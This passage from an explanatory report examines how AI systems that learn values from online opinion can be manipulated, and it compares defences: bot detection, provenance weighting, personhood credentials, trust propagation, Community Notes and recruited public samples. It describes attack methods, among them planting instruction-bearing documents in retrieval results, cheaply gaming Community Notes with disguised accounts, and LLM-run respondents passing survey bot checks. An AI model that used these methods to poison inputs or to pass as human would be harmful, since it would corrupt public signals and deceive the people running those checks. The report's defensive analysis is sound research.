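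Some platforms make coordinated accounts harder to detect by encouraging users to imitate each other. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a method that links TikTok accounts by upload times, captions and video content, then isolates the densely connected groups. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) warns that its similarity measures probably picked up many ordinary users who were imitating each other as TikTok encourages them to.

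Deleting groups of accounts that look coordinated would be particularly damaging to a system that is supposed to learn what people value. A sudden burst of similar posts may come from a hired bot farm, or from many people who have just discovered they share a grievance. Large protests are among the clearest signs that values are changing, and a strict filter would remove the protesters' posts first.

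### Following a campaign across platforms

A large campaign can look small on any one platform. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Minici et al., 2024) compared the links that accounts shared on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election, and found groups that promoted Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X. Nobody had labelled the accounts in advance, so the study could not measure an error rate. It compared wording only within each platform, because Telegram chats and tweets differ too much in length and style to compare with each other.

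A detection method that works on one platform does not always work on another. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026) describes an attempt to apply a method that had worked on Telegram to 246 Reddit posts about Venezuela. The posts were too scattered across time and communities to compare.

Outside researchers have also lost much of their access to data. People checked about 520 accounts a day on Botometer in June 2023, but none by early July, after Twitter tightened access. The service returned in September 2024, but only to provide past scores. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, a research tool that no longer exists. Telegram still lets researchers collect data from public channels, which may be one reason recent studies use it.

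Public tests of detection methods rely heavily on old operations, and independent researchers can seldom check a platform's claims about current ones. An AI developer that collects posts from someone else's platform faces the same limits. It can compare the posts' wording and timing, but it can't see the private account records that the platform's investigators use.

### How much detection raises the cost

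Attackers change their methods once they know how a detector works. Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Influence Campaigns* that publicising how investigators found a campaign can help later campaigns hide. But if detection methods are kept secret, outsiders can't find out whose posts a filter removes. A reasonable compromise would be to publish error rates for different political groups, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend, and to let independent auditors confidentially inspect the features the detector uses.

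Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that defenders should aim to make attacks more expensive and riskier, since no detector will stop them all. They expect attackers to train groups of AI-run accounts to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

The cost of evading detection depends on what the attacker has to change. Rewording posts and spreading them over six hours costs almost nothing with a language model, but posting less often from each account is more expensive because it requires more accounts. An attacker who wants 2,000 posts in a week needs 72 accounts if each posts four times a day. If a detector forces each account down to one post a day, the attacker has to create and maintain 286 accounts, roughly four times as many. This is a small obstacle if accounts cost almost nothing.

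Detection is useful against large, careless campaigns, and it probably stops many attackers who won't spend much. It's a poor defence against a patient attacker who needs only a few hundred accounts to change the result on a closely divided question. It also does nothing about real people whom a campaign has already persuaded.

### Delay and rate limits

An operator can make up for some of these weaknesses by leaving a new account's posts out of the value signal for, say, three months. In that time the platform may remove the account, and detectors will have more activity to analyse. In the Reddit study, the text-based detector's score rose from 74.2% after an account's first three actions to 89.7% after fifty. The simplest behaviour-based detector gained much less from waiting, rising from 91.4% to 94.4%. The delay also excludes genuine newcomers for three months, and an attacker can get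 around it by creating accounts early and leaving them dormant.

Another way to limit a campaign's effect is to cap how fast the system's aims can change. If measured support for a policy can move by at most $c$ percentage points a day, and the operator takes $T$ days to discover a campaign, the campaign can shift measured support by no more than $cT$ points, however many accounts it has. With a cap of 0.1 points a day and a campaign that goes unnoticed for 30 days, the limit is 3 points. Without a cap, 2,000 fake accounts could move measured support from 40% to 50% on the first day. Slow updating of the kind Tomašev and colleagues describe gives weaker protection, because a larger false reading still produces a larger shift.

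No study described here has tested such a cap on an AI system, but a genuine change of 20 points would take 200 days to register. The cap should not apply to corrections. Once investigators have identified the fakes, the operator can immediately recalculate the signal without them, provided it has kept the original data.

A cap protects a system that responds gradually to opinion better than one that acts on a majority. If real support is 49%, a campaign needs only ten days at 0.1 points a day to reach 50%. A system that changes its advice at 50% would also need a wider margin, such as 55% support for several months. Chatbots that look up posts while answering are harder to slow down, because people often want to know what happened today. An operator could let such a chatbot report new posts immediately, but make it wait before treating them as evidence of what the public wants.

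## Weighting opinion by its source

A bot detector either keeps an account's posts or throws them out. An operator who is unsure can count every post but give some more influence than others, an approach known as provenance weighting. Let $x_i$ be 1 if post $i$ supports a policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the weight the operator gives to the post's source. Measured support is then the weighted average

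$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every account has the same weight, the weighted result is simply the share of posts on each side. Suppose again that 10,000 real people post once each and 40% of them are in favour, so that 2,000 fake supporters produce a tie. If verified accounts have a weight of 1, unverified accounts have a weight of 0.1, and only the fakes are unverified, the attacker needs 20,000 fakes to produce the same tie. But many real people will also be unverified. If half of the real people on each side are, the attacker needs only 11,000 fakes, and 5,000 real people have lost nine-tenths of their influence.

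Weighting also gives attackers more reason to take over a trusted source, as hackers did with the Associated Press's Twitter account. Capping each source's weight limits the damage. If no source has more than 1% of the total weight, taking over one cannot move measured support by more than one percentage point.

### Lists of sources

The simplest weights are 0 and 1. An exclusion list gives the sites on it a weight of 0 and every other site a weight of 1, including sites nobody has examined. An approved list gives unexamined sites a weight of 0, which keeps out new propaganda outlets but also new local newspapers and many publishers in languages with few speakers.

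GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites by comparing 34 of Claude's answers produced without the list to matching answers produced with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change (10 against 13). A gap of three could easily be due to chance in samples this small, so the test can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

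The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had no obvious motive to publish a disappointing result. It describes its core output as a "Dynamic Exclusion List" of high-risk news sites, and technology companies that license the list help fund the organization, according to the encyclopedia article *Global Disinformation Index*. Even so, GDI calls such lists a partial solution.

The most likely explanation is that a list blocks certain publishers, but other publishers can repeat their claims. For example, a defence ministry announces that its troops have captured a village, state news agencies report it, and an unlisted site translates the report without naming its origin. The chatbot blocks the agencies but still finds the translation, and in a data void no reputable site contradicts it.

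DFRLab described a case in 2026 in which Russia-friendly stories about drones in the Baltic region reached Latin America and Africa through channels in Spanish, Portuguese and French. DFRLab also investigated a Morocco-based YouTube channel that gave airtime to people under EU sanctions and had over 10.5 million views.

An operator could try to weight claims by their origin, so that ten copies of one ministry statement count as a single source. This requires tracing each copy to its origin, which is hard even for an auditor. In GDI's test, for example, one of the two ways Claude searched the web produced no citations, so GDI had to work out the sources from the wording of the answers.

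### Estimating reliability automatically

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each document's relevance to the question by a reliability score for its source. Nobody can rate every source by hand, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, calculate reliability scores by checking sources against one another.

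Their software starts with a set of factual questions. A language model answers each question several times, using only one source's documents each time. The software discards answers that the documents don't support and groups together answers that mean the same thing. Every source begins with a weight of 1, and the answer with the most weight behind it counts as provisionally correct. The software then works out each source's reliability $r_i$, the share of its answers that match the provisional ones, and sets its new weight to

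$$w_i = N r_i - 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of sources. It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time ends up with a weight of about 7.1, and one that is right 10% of the time with about −0.1.

When a user asks a question, the software checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it finds four with relevant content. It then gives the answer with the greatest total weight. Stopping at four saves a great deal of computing and lowers accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four gave 76.8% accuracy on one set of questions, compared with 78.0% when the software consulted them all.

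To simulate an attack, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources and raised the number of hostile ones from one to seven. The hostile sources were right only 10% of the time, and the others 90%. A plain majority vote did much worse once more than four sources were hostile, while the weighted method's performance fell far less.

Presumably it could do so because the hostile sources did not all tell the same lies. Suppose instead that five of the nine always gave the same false answers, as an organised campaign can arrange, and the other four always told the truth. The liars would win the first vote and receive a weight of 8 each, while the honest sources would receive −1. Further rounds would confirm the mistake.

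Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a news account on X by checking their claims against Google News. For one politician the estimate was 17.5%, close to the 16.5% calculated from fact-checkers' verdicts. For the news account the estimate was too low, at 66% compared with a true figure of about 74%, because few other sources had covered such recent events. They acknowledge that specialised topics have the same problem, and warn that hackers could take over a reliable source and publish falsehoods before its score changes.

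On moral questions, the software would measure only how often a source agrees with the majority. A religious minority that disagrees with most people on most questions would get very little weight, even though none of its members had said anything false.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, start from a search engine's ranking because they assume attackers find it harder to plant a document near the top. Their software has a model answer the question from each document separately, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The software then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of a planted document getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, if the attacker controls no more than a fifth of them and the second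 model rarely misses a contradiction.

In one test, a document planted among ten search results contained instructions for what the model should answer. The table gives the share of correct answers to questions about the news.

| Model and method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
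| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary retrieval | 64% | 48% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% |

These are good results for facts, but the same method could badly distort a summary of opinion. If six of ten articles support a policy and four oppose it, the largest set without a contradiction is the six that support it, and the model would write its answer as though nobody disagreed.

### One person, one weight

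A developer who wants to know what people think could weight opinions by person instead of by publisher. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at every online service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. A service can still tell when somebody tries to sign up twice with the same credential.

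Such an issuer would be the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary to stop Sybil attacks. An operator could give each credential a total weight of 1, divided among all its holder's posts, so that posting twenty times would give the holder no extra weight. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. This weakens the limit somewhat, because 400 people could obtain 2,000 credentials from five issuers that didn't compare records.

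*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes credentials that can also prove an attribute such as age. A developer could use them to give more weight to age groups that seldom post, as pollsters do with underrepresented groups, but people would have to reveal more about themselves.

The best-known working system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and was co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* reports that 18 million people had been scanned by April 2026. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes the company's struggle to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Credentials based on government documents would reach more people, but Adler and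 colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document. A system that counted only credential holders would leave them out.

People can also sell a credential or rent it out. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relays reports that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, the company behind Worldcoin put the problem at a few hundred cases and admitted that its precautions "do not fully protect against collusion". CovertSwarm, a security firm, cites a 2025 paper that documented a trade in World IDs in China, Cambodia and Kenya. The same paper found that some operators on a rival system, Idena, had controlled other people's verified accounts from the moment of registration.

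Even a credential that is never transferred proves only that its holder is a real person, so someone paid to post an opinion passes the check as easily as someone who believes it. Credentials still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to recruit 2,000 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme, instead of opening 2,000 accounts.

The privacy objection concerns both the data and people's fears about it. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* describes the network's repeated conflicts with data regulators, including one in Chile over the biometrics of minors. Adler and colleagues propose a design that keeps the issuer from tracing what holders do online, but they accept that people may not believe this and may speak less freely. People with reason to fear their government would probably be among the first to stay silent,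 so the system would underestimate how many people disagree with the government.

### Trust that flows through friendships

A social network can estimate which accounts are real without documents or iris scans, by looking at who is friends with whom. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, describe a method called SybilRank. Staff first verify a few accounts and give them all the trust in the network. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends, so that account $v$ has

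$$T_{\text{new}}(v) = \sum_{u\ \text{a friend of}\ v} \frac{T_{\text{old}}(u)}{\deg(u)},$$

where $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends $u$ has. The process stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

The process has to stop early, because if it ran indefinitely, real and fake accounts would end up with the same trust per friend. Trust can reach the fake accounts only through their friendships with real users, so if there are few of these friendships, little trust reaches the fake accounts before the process stops.

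Cao and colleagues proved that if the fakes have $g$ friendships with real users, at most on the order of $g\log n$ fakes can rank above real accounts, where $n$ is the size of the network. Creating more fakes doesn't raise this limit unless they also befriend real people. The proof assumes that real users are well connected to one another and that the attacker's friendships fall at random among them. The limit is useful only if $g$ is small, so it must be hard for fakes to befriend real people.

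At first this seemed to hold at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. But in *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) pointed out that an attacker could buy links to 1,000 users for $26 or less. When they tested SybilRank at Tuenti, only 43% of the 20,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious were fake.

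Íntegro, a system for detecting fake accounts, predicts which real users are likely to accept a friend request from a fake account and reduces the trust that flows through those users' friendships. An attacker can make a fake account behave like a real one but can't control how real users behave. Of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest, 95% were fake.

Cao and colleagues meant their ranking to guide human moderators, who can correct its errors. An AI developer who used the trust scores directly as weights would have no such check, and would give little weight to newcomers and people with few connections. At Tuenti, staff spread the starting accounts across the network's main communities so that real users everywhere would receive some trust. If staff overlooked a community, its members would lose influence even though no one had judged them to be fake. The method also relies on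 mutual friendships, so it suits Facebook better than X, where people can follow others who don't follow them back.

### Agreement across divides

Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts, weights people by how unlike one another they are. Contributors write notes and rate each other's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how the software decides which notes to publish. It models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

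$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The software infers a scale from past ratings that usually matches political leaning, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on that scale. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's general helpfulness. X normally publishes a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

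In effect, the software plots the ratings by the raters' positions, draws a straight line through them, and measures the line's height in the middle. Suppose everyone at +0.5 rates a note 1 and everyone at −0.5 rates it 0. Leaving aside the raters' generosity and some technical adjustments, the height in the middle is 0.5. Extra supporters on one side don't move the line, so the height is the same with 100 supporters or 10,000. If both sides rate the note 1, the height is 1.

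This approach is attractive for values because it doesn't need a correct answer. It also gives little influence to a crowd of fake accounts that all hold the same views. But an attacker can make the accounts seem to disagree. Each account first rates other notes as a left-winger, a centrist or a right-winger would, and then they all rate the target note as helpful. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, which ended up spread across most of the scale after each had rated 100 existing notes.

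Using X's data from January 2025, they calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to be published. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten ratings were enough for 7.0% if attackers could reach only the positions in the simulation, and for 10.7% if they could reach the whole range. No note already below the "not helpful" threshold could be published with so few ratings. At $3 a month for each account's phone number and five cents' worth of time per rating, ten ratings would cost $30.50.

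The calculation also showed that if all of a note's supporters are on the left, an account on the far left can sometimes raise the note's score by rating it "not helpful". The low rating at the edge tilts the line, which makes it higher in the middle.

These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and checks a note's score without its most active raters. Because of the study, X now recalculates scores using only ratings from contributors it has asked to rate, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing roughly $3,000 a note. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they know the system well but aren't independent judges of the remedy.

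Blocking good notes throughout the system takes many more people than publishing one bad note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 12% of them (about 1,290) consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, without coordinating, the software published no helpful notes at all. The code removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but once there were enough bad raters, they changed those decisions. A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted.

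Even when nobody cheated, the software left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the simulations meant to resemble real rating patterns. In X's actual data, only 7.9% of notes had "helpful" status and 88.1% were waiting for more ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that X added a second model in late 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings. Selvam and colleagues used data from before that change, and requiring fewer ratings could make some attacks easier.

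An AI system that learned values this way would learn little about the questions that divide people. It could also mistake a shared prejudice for common ground. If left and right both look down on a small ethnic group, a hostile statement about that group would score well, because X's scale has only one dimension and does not count the group's members as a separate side.

### Who sets the weights

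Whoever sets the weights can change the measured opinion without faking any posts. Critics have accused the Global Disinformation Index's exclusion list of political bias. The organization says the US government barred its chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling to the United States under an immigration policy that a federal court has since suspended. Issuers of personhood credentials would have similar power over the weights. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then count for less or not at all.

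Publishing the weights, like publishing detection methods, helps both auditors and attackers. X releases the Community Notes code, and all the ratings after a 48-hour delay. Selvam and colleagues used both to find the weakness. An attacker could use the same files to predict where any note will fall on the scale. Selvam and colleagues estimate that processing the text of every note for this purpose would cost no more than $20.

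## Using other sources of values instead

Filtering, weighting and rate limits are all ways to keep using online opinion. Instead of taking values from live posts, votes and clicks, a developer could use a recruited sample of the public, the law, or a document written by its own staff.

### The case for refusing

Counting posts mismeasures public opinion even when nobody cheats, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 40% of the public support a policy and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to post about it. Supporters then write about 57% of the posts. The error would be the same with ten million posts as with ten thousand, because it comes from who decided to write. To correct it, the operator would have to know how much more likely supporters are to post, which requires a survey that includes people who never post. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually be within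 about three percentage points of the true level of support.

Attackers have more reason to manipulate an AI system as it becomes more important, because the reward for influencing it grows while the price of a fake account stays the same. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, expect many groups to try to influence AI behaviour to gain power, and add that an AI system could do the same. If attackers can easily manipulate the training target, a model can learn that target perfectly and still serve them.

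### The case against refusing

If a developer stops following online opinion, someone else has to choose the AI's values, possibly a few employees, and their choices can go out of date. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades to respond, while technology changes much faster. Online posts can show a change of opinion within days.

An AI company's employees also lack a public mandate, and the public cannot vote them out. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concedes that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

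It may be easier to take control of an AI system's values from inside the company that develops it than from outside. An attacker might need thousands of accounts to change an online majority but only one employee with the right access to change the system directly, as the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions showed.

These objections count against letting a small group decide, but they don't show that live online opinion is the right alternative. A developer could at least partly answer the objection that a small group lacks a mandate by asking a properly chosen sample of the public. Speed is the one advantage of online opinion that is hard to get from the substitutes.

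### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried such a sample. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company did not track. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

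Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, the software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement $s$ a score for agreement across the groups:

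$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

A statement scores 0.49 if 98% of one group and 50% of the other agree with it. If the first group is twice the size of the second, 82% of all participants agree, but the statement still falls below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

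Finally, Huang and colleagues merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

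The contents of the two constitutions are better evidence for consulting the public. Only about half of their concepts overlapped. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities, a subject Anthropic's document did not specifically address. A small group of well-meaning authors can evidently miss things that a thousand other people would raise.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The agreement score does protect the smaller of the two groups, but not a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

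An infiltrator can also use the score to block statements. Statements received an average of at most about 140 votes each, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. Suppose 40 of those 50 people agree with a statement, along with 95% of the larger group, so that it scores 0.76 and passes. Three infiltrators who vote with the smaller group on most subjects but against this statement would lower its score to about 0.72, just below the cutoff. Getting a statement accepted is harder because it needs broad agreement in both groups.

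The organisers had far more influence than any participant. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which submissions were irrelevant, and set the cutoff. Huang and colleagues had several people make the merging decisions independently, acknowledged these choices, and published the data so that others could check them. It is much harder for an outsider to check how a ranking algorithm responds to millions of clicks.

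### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank answers to prompts rather than write principles. The participants lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

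The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with one another. It also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

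Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when ranking single answers, such as mass political persuasion under a more permissive rule. The Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 included several clarifications based on this exercise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Because the participants only advised, an attacker who got into the sample could have got a proposal considered but could not have secured its adoption. The participants' advisory role also weakens the claim to a public mandate. OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and decided which to accept, and it did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

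### Interviews about personal choices

Statements like those on Polis are free text. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that free text is open to slogans and lobbying because any sentence can count as a value. The paper proposes restricting what can count. For example, a system might accept only the things a person attends to when making a choice because they matter in themselves, and exclude those that are only a means to something else.

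Klingefjord and two co-authors, who also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, had already tried this with 500 Americans, recruited through the research platform Prolific to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If someone began with "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life and what had mattered to them then. The result was a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants produced one.

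GPT-4 also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and judged whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the software drew a link from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The software picked the winning values using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a value a high score if other high-scoring values link to it.

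This lets a few people's experience count for more than it would in a simple vote. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

Klingefjord and colleagues claim their method is somewhat robust to slogans, but not to malicious participants. Their evidence is that people who began with ideological statements felt just as well represented by their final cards as everyone else. This shows that the interview did not alienate them, but it is little evidence of whether an organised group could change the outcome.

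Such a group might not need many members. Five hundred people judging three stories each make 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 for each of the 100 links. If six people accept a link and nine reject it, four infiltrators can reverse the result. A false link from a top-ranked value to the attacker's favourite would also pass on much of the top-ranked value's score. The infiltrators could not choose their stories, but the software picked stories related to each person's own value, so claiming a suitable value would improve their chances of judging the link they wanted.

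Whoever controls the interviewing model may have even more influence. GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change in values look plausible, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more research is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

### When the respondents are machines

A language model can invent a personal story when an interviewer asks for one. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completed online surveys by itself. It answered as a persona with a particular age, education and income, stored its earlier answers, and matched its writing to the persona's education.

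The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It also got past questions meant to expose machines by asking for something few people could do, because it could pretend not to know the answer. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Each response cost about five cents, much less than surveys usually pay participants.

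In a sample of 1,000 people split 49% to 51%, adding 50 of these respondents to the minority side would raise it to 51.4%, for about $2.50. The attacker would still have to get past the recruiting company's own checks and find the right survey while it was open. But if people knew that a survey would set the values of a widely used chatbot, attackers would have good reason to try.

Choosing participants at random is a much stronger defence than questioning volunteers more cleverly. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 names from a register of 100 million adults, and an attacker has 10,000 helpers on that register. On average, every ten such samples would include only one helper. Creating more online accounts would not help the attacker, because the accounts are not on the register. The developer would have to interview participants in person or supervise them, because they might otherwise let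 a chatbot answer. This would cost more than an online panel, and some bias would return if many of those selected refused to take part.

### Law as a record of what people want

Developers could also use decisions that democratic institutions have already made. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy*, Nay and Daily (2022) argue that lawmaking combines citizens' preferences into rules, flexible standards and precedents that cover a very wide range of situations. They estimate that the US federal government produces about a million pages of bills and regulations a year, and propose training models to find the goals behind this material.

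Nay and Daily use "comprehension" to mean doing well on new examples of a task the model was trained on, and "understanding" to mean applying what it has learned to a different task. For example, a model trained only on older law would show understanding if it could read Europe's data protection regulation for the first time and correctly judge whether a company's privacy policy complied.

Their own case study tests only comprehension. For each US public company, their system identified relevant bills and predicted whether each would help or harm the company and whether it would pass. They used these predictions to build portfolios of companies that should gain or lose from each party's policies, then compared the portfolios' returns with the market's expectations about elections. Good results would show that the system can tell which firms a bill would help or harm, such as that a tobacco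 tax hurts cigarette companies, but not that it can judge whether the tax is fair.

Law is harder to fake than online opinion because bots can't pass legislation. Lobbyists can influence it, but they have to work through officials whose votes and decisions are often public. A developer worried about manipulation should give enacted law much more weight than proposed bills, since a single sympathetic legislator may be enough to introduce a bill.

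The larger problem is that the law leaves a lot out. Lying to a friend is usually legal, and a chatbot that treated everything legal as acceptable would give bad personal advice. Nay and Daily accept that policy omits many important values and that policymaking is imperfect. Laws also differ between countries, and an undemocratic government's laws may reflect little of what its citizens want.

### Documents written by developers

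Anthropic published a new 84-page constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution's primary audience as Claude. The constitution explains why Anthropic chose the values it did and how to balance them when they conflict. Claude is supposed to be "broadly safe", which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, and "broadly ethical", which includes being honest.

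OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override its defaults, but not its hard rules.

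These documents change more often than the case against refusal suggests. OpenAI announced four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, on topics including software agents that act on a user's behalf, users with delusions, and teenagers. A company can evidently revise its values several times a year without following online opinion from day to day.

Publication also makes capture from inside easier to detect, because outsiders can compare one version with the next. But it doesn't reveal secret changes to the training data or the instructions a chatbot receives. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach something else. So when a model departs from the document, outsiders may struggle to tell sabotage from a mistake. Independent tests of each released model would help detect both.

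The objection to free text also applies to constitutions, since they are text too. In an example from *Full-Stack Alignment*, a model has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and the instruction does not determine which it should do. A longer document with reasons and examples is less ambiguous, but whoever interprets the parts that remain unclear still has considerable influence.

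### Aspirations instead of attitudes

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's observed preferences would be the wrong target even if nobody manipulated them. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but when they rate answers they often reward agreement and flattery. Kazeev and Phan also cite research showing that false news spread faster than true news online because people chose to share it, not because of bots, so removing the bots would not fix the problem.

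One proposal is to train AI systems to be as competent as possible within three limits: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would use something other than approval to check that a model stays within each limit. For example, they could score its forecasts against what happened, or test whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. The model could help write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. It would refuse to help arrange a bribe even where bribery is common.

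The proposal treats honesty as a limit that no gain in other goals can override, because lies can improve results. For example, a patient who overestimates a treatment may take it more reliably, so a model rewarded only for the patient's recovery could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits.

This would protect well against some of the attacks in earlier sections, because fake posts can't change whether a forecast came true. But the proposal is much less useful where people disagree about what to aim for, and those are the questions on which an attacker would most like to fake public opinion. Kazeev and Phan accept that somebody must decide whether to judge educational advice by the student's later earnings, independence or contribution to civic life, and they leave such choices to users and to legitimate disagreement.

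Kazeev and Phan say their limits express people's "aspirations", meaning what they want from AI when they reflect on it. To check this, a developer would have to ask people, and would again need a sample that attackers could not easily join. Otherwise, the developer would have to trust the judgement of whoever chose the limits.

Requiring lawfulness also gives governments some control over models. Kazeev and Phan note that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, even false ones. In that case, a developer cannot satisfy all three limits and must either obey or leave the market.

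### Why refusal is only partial

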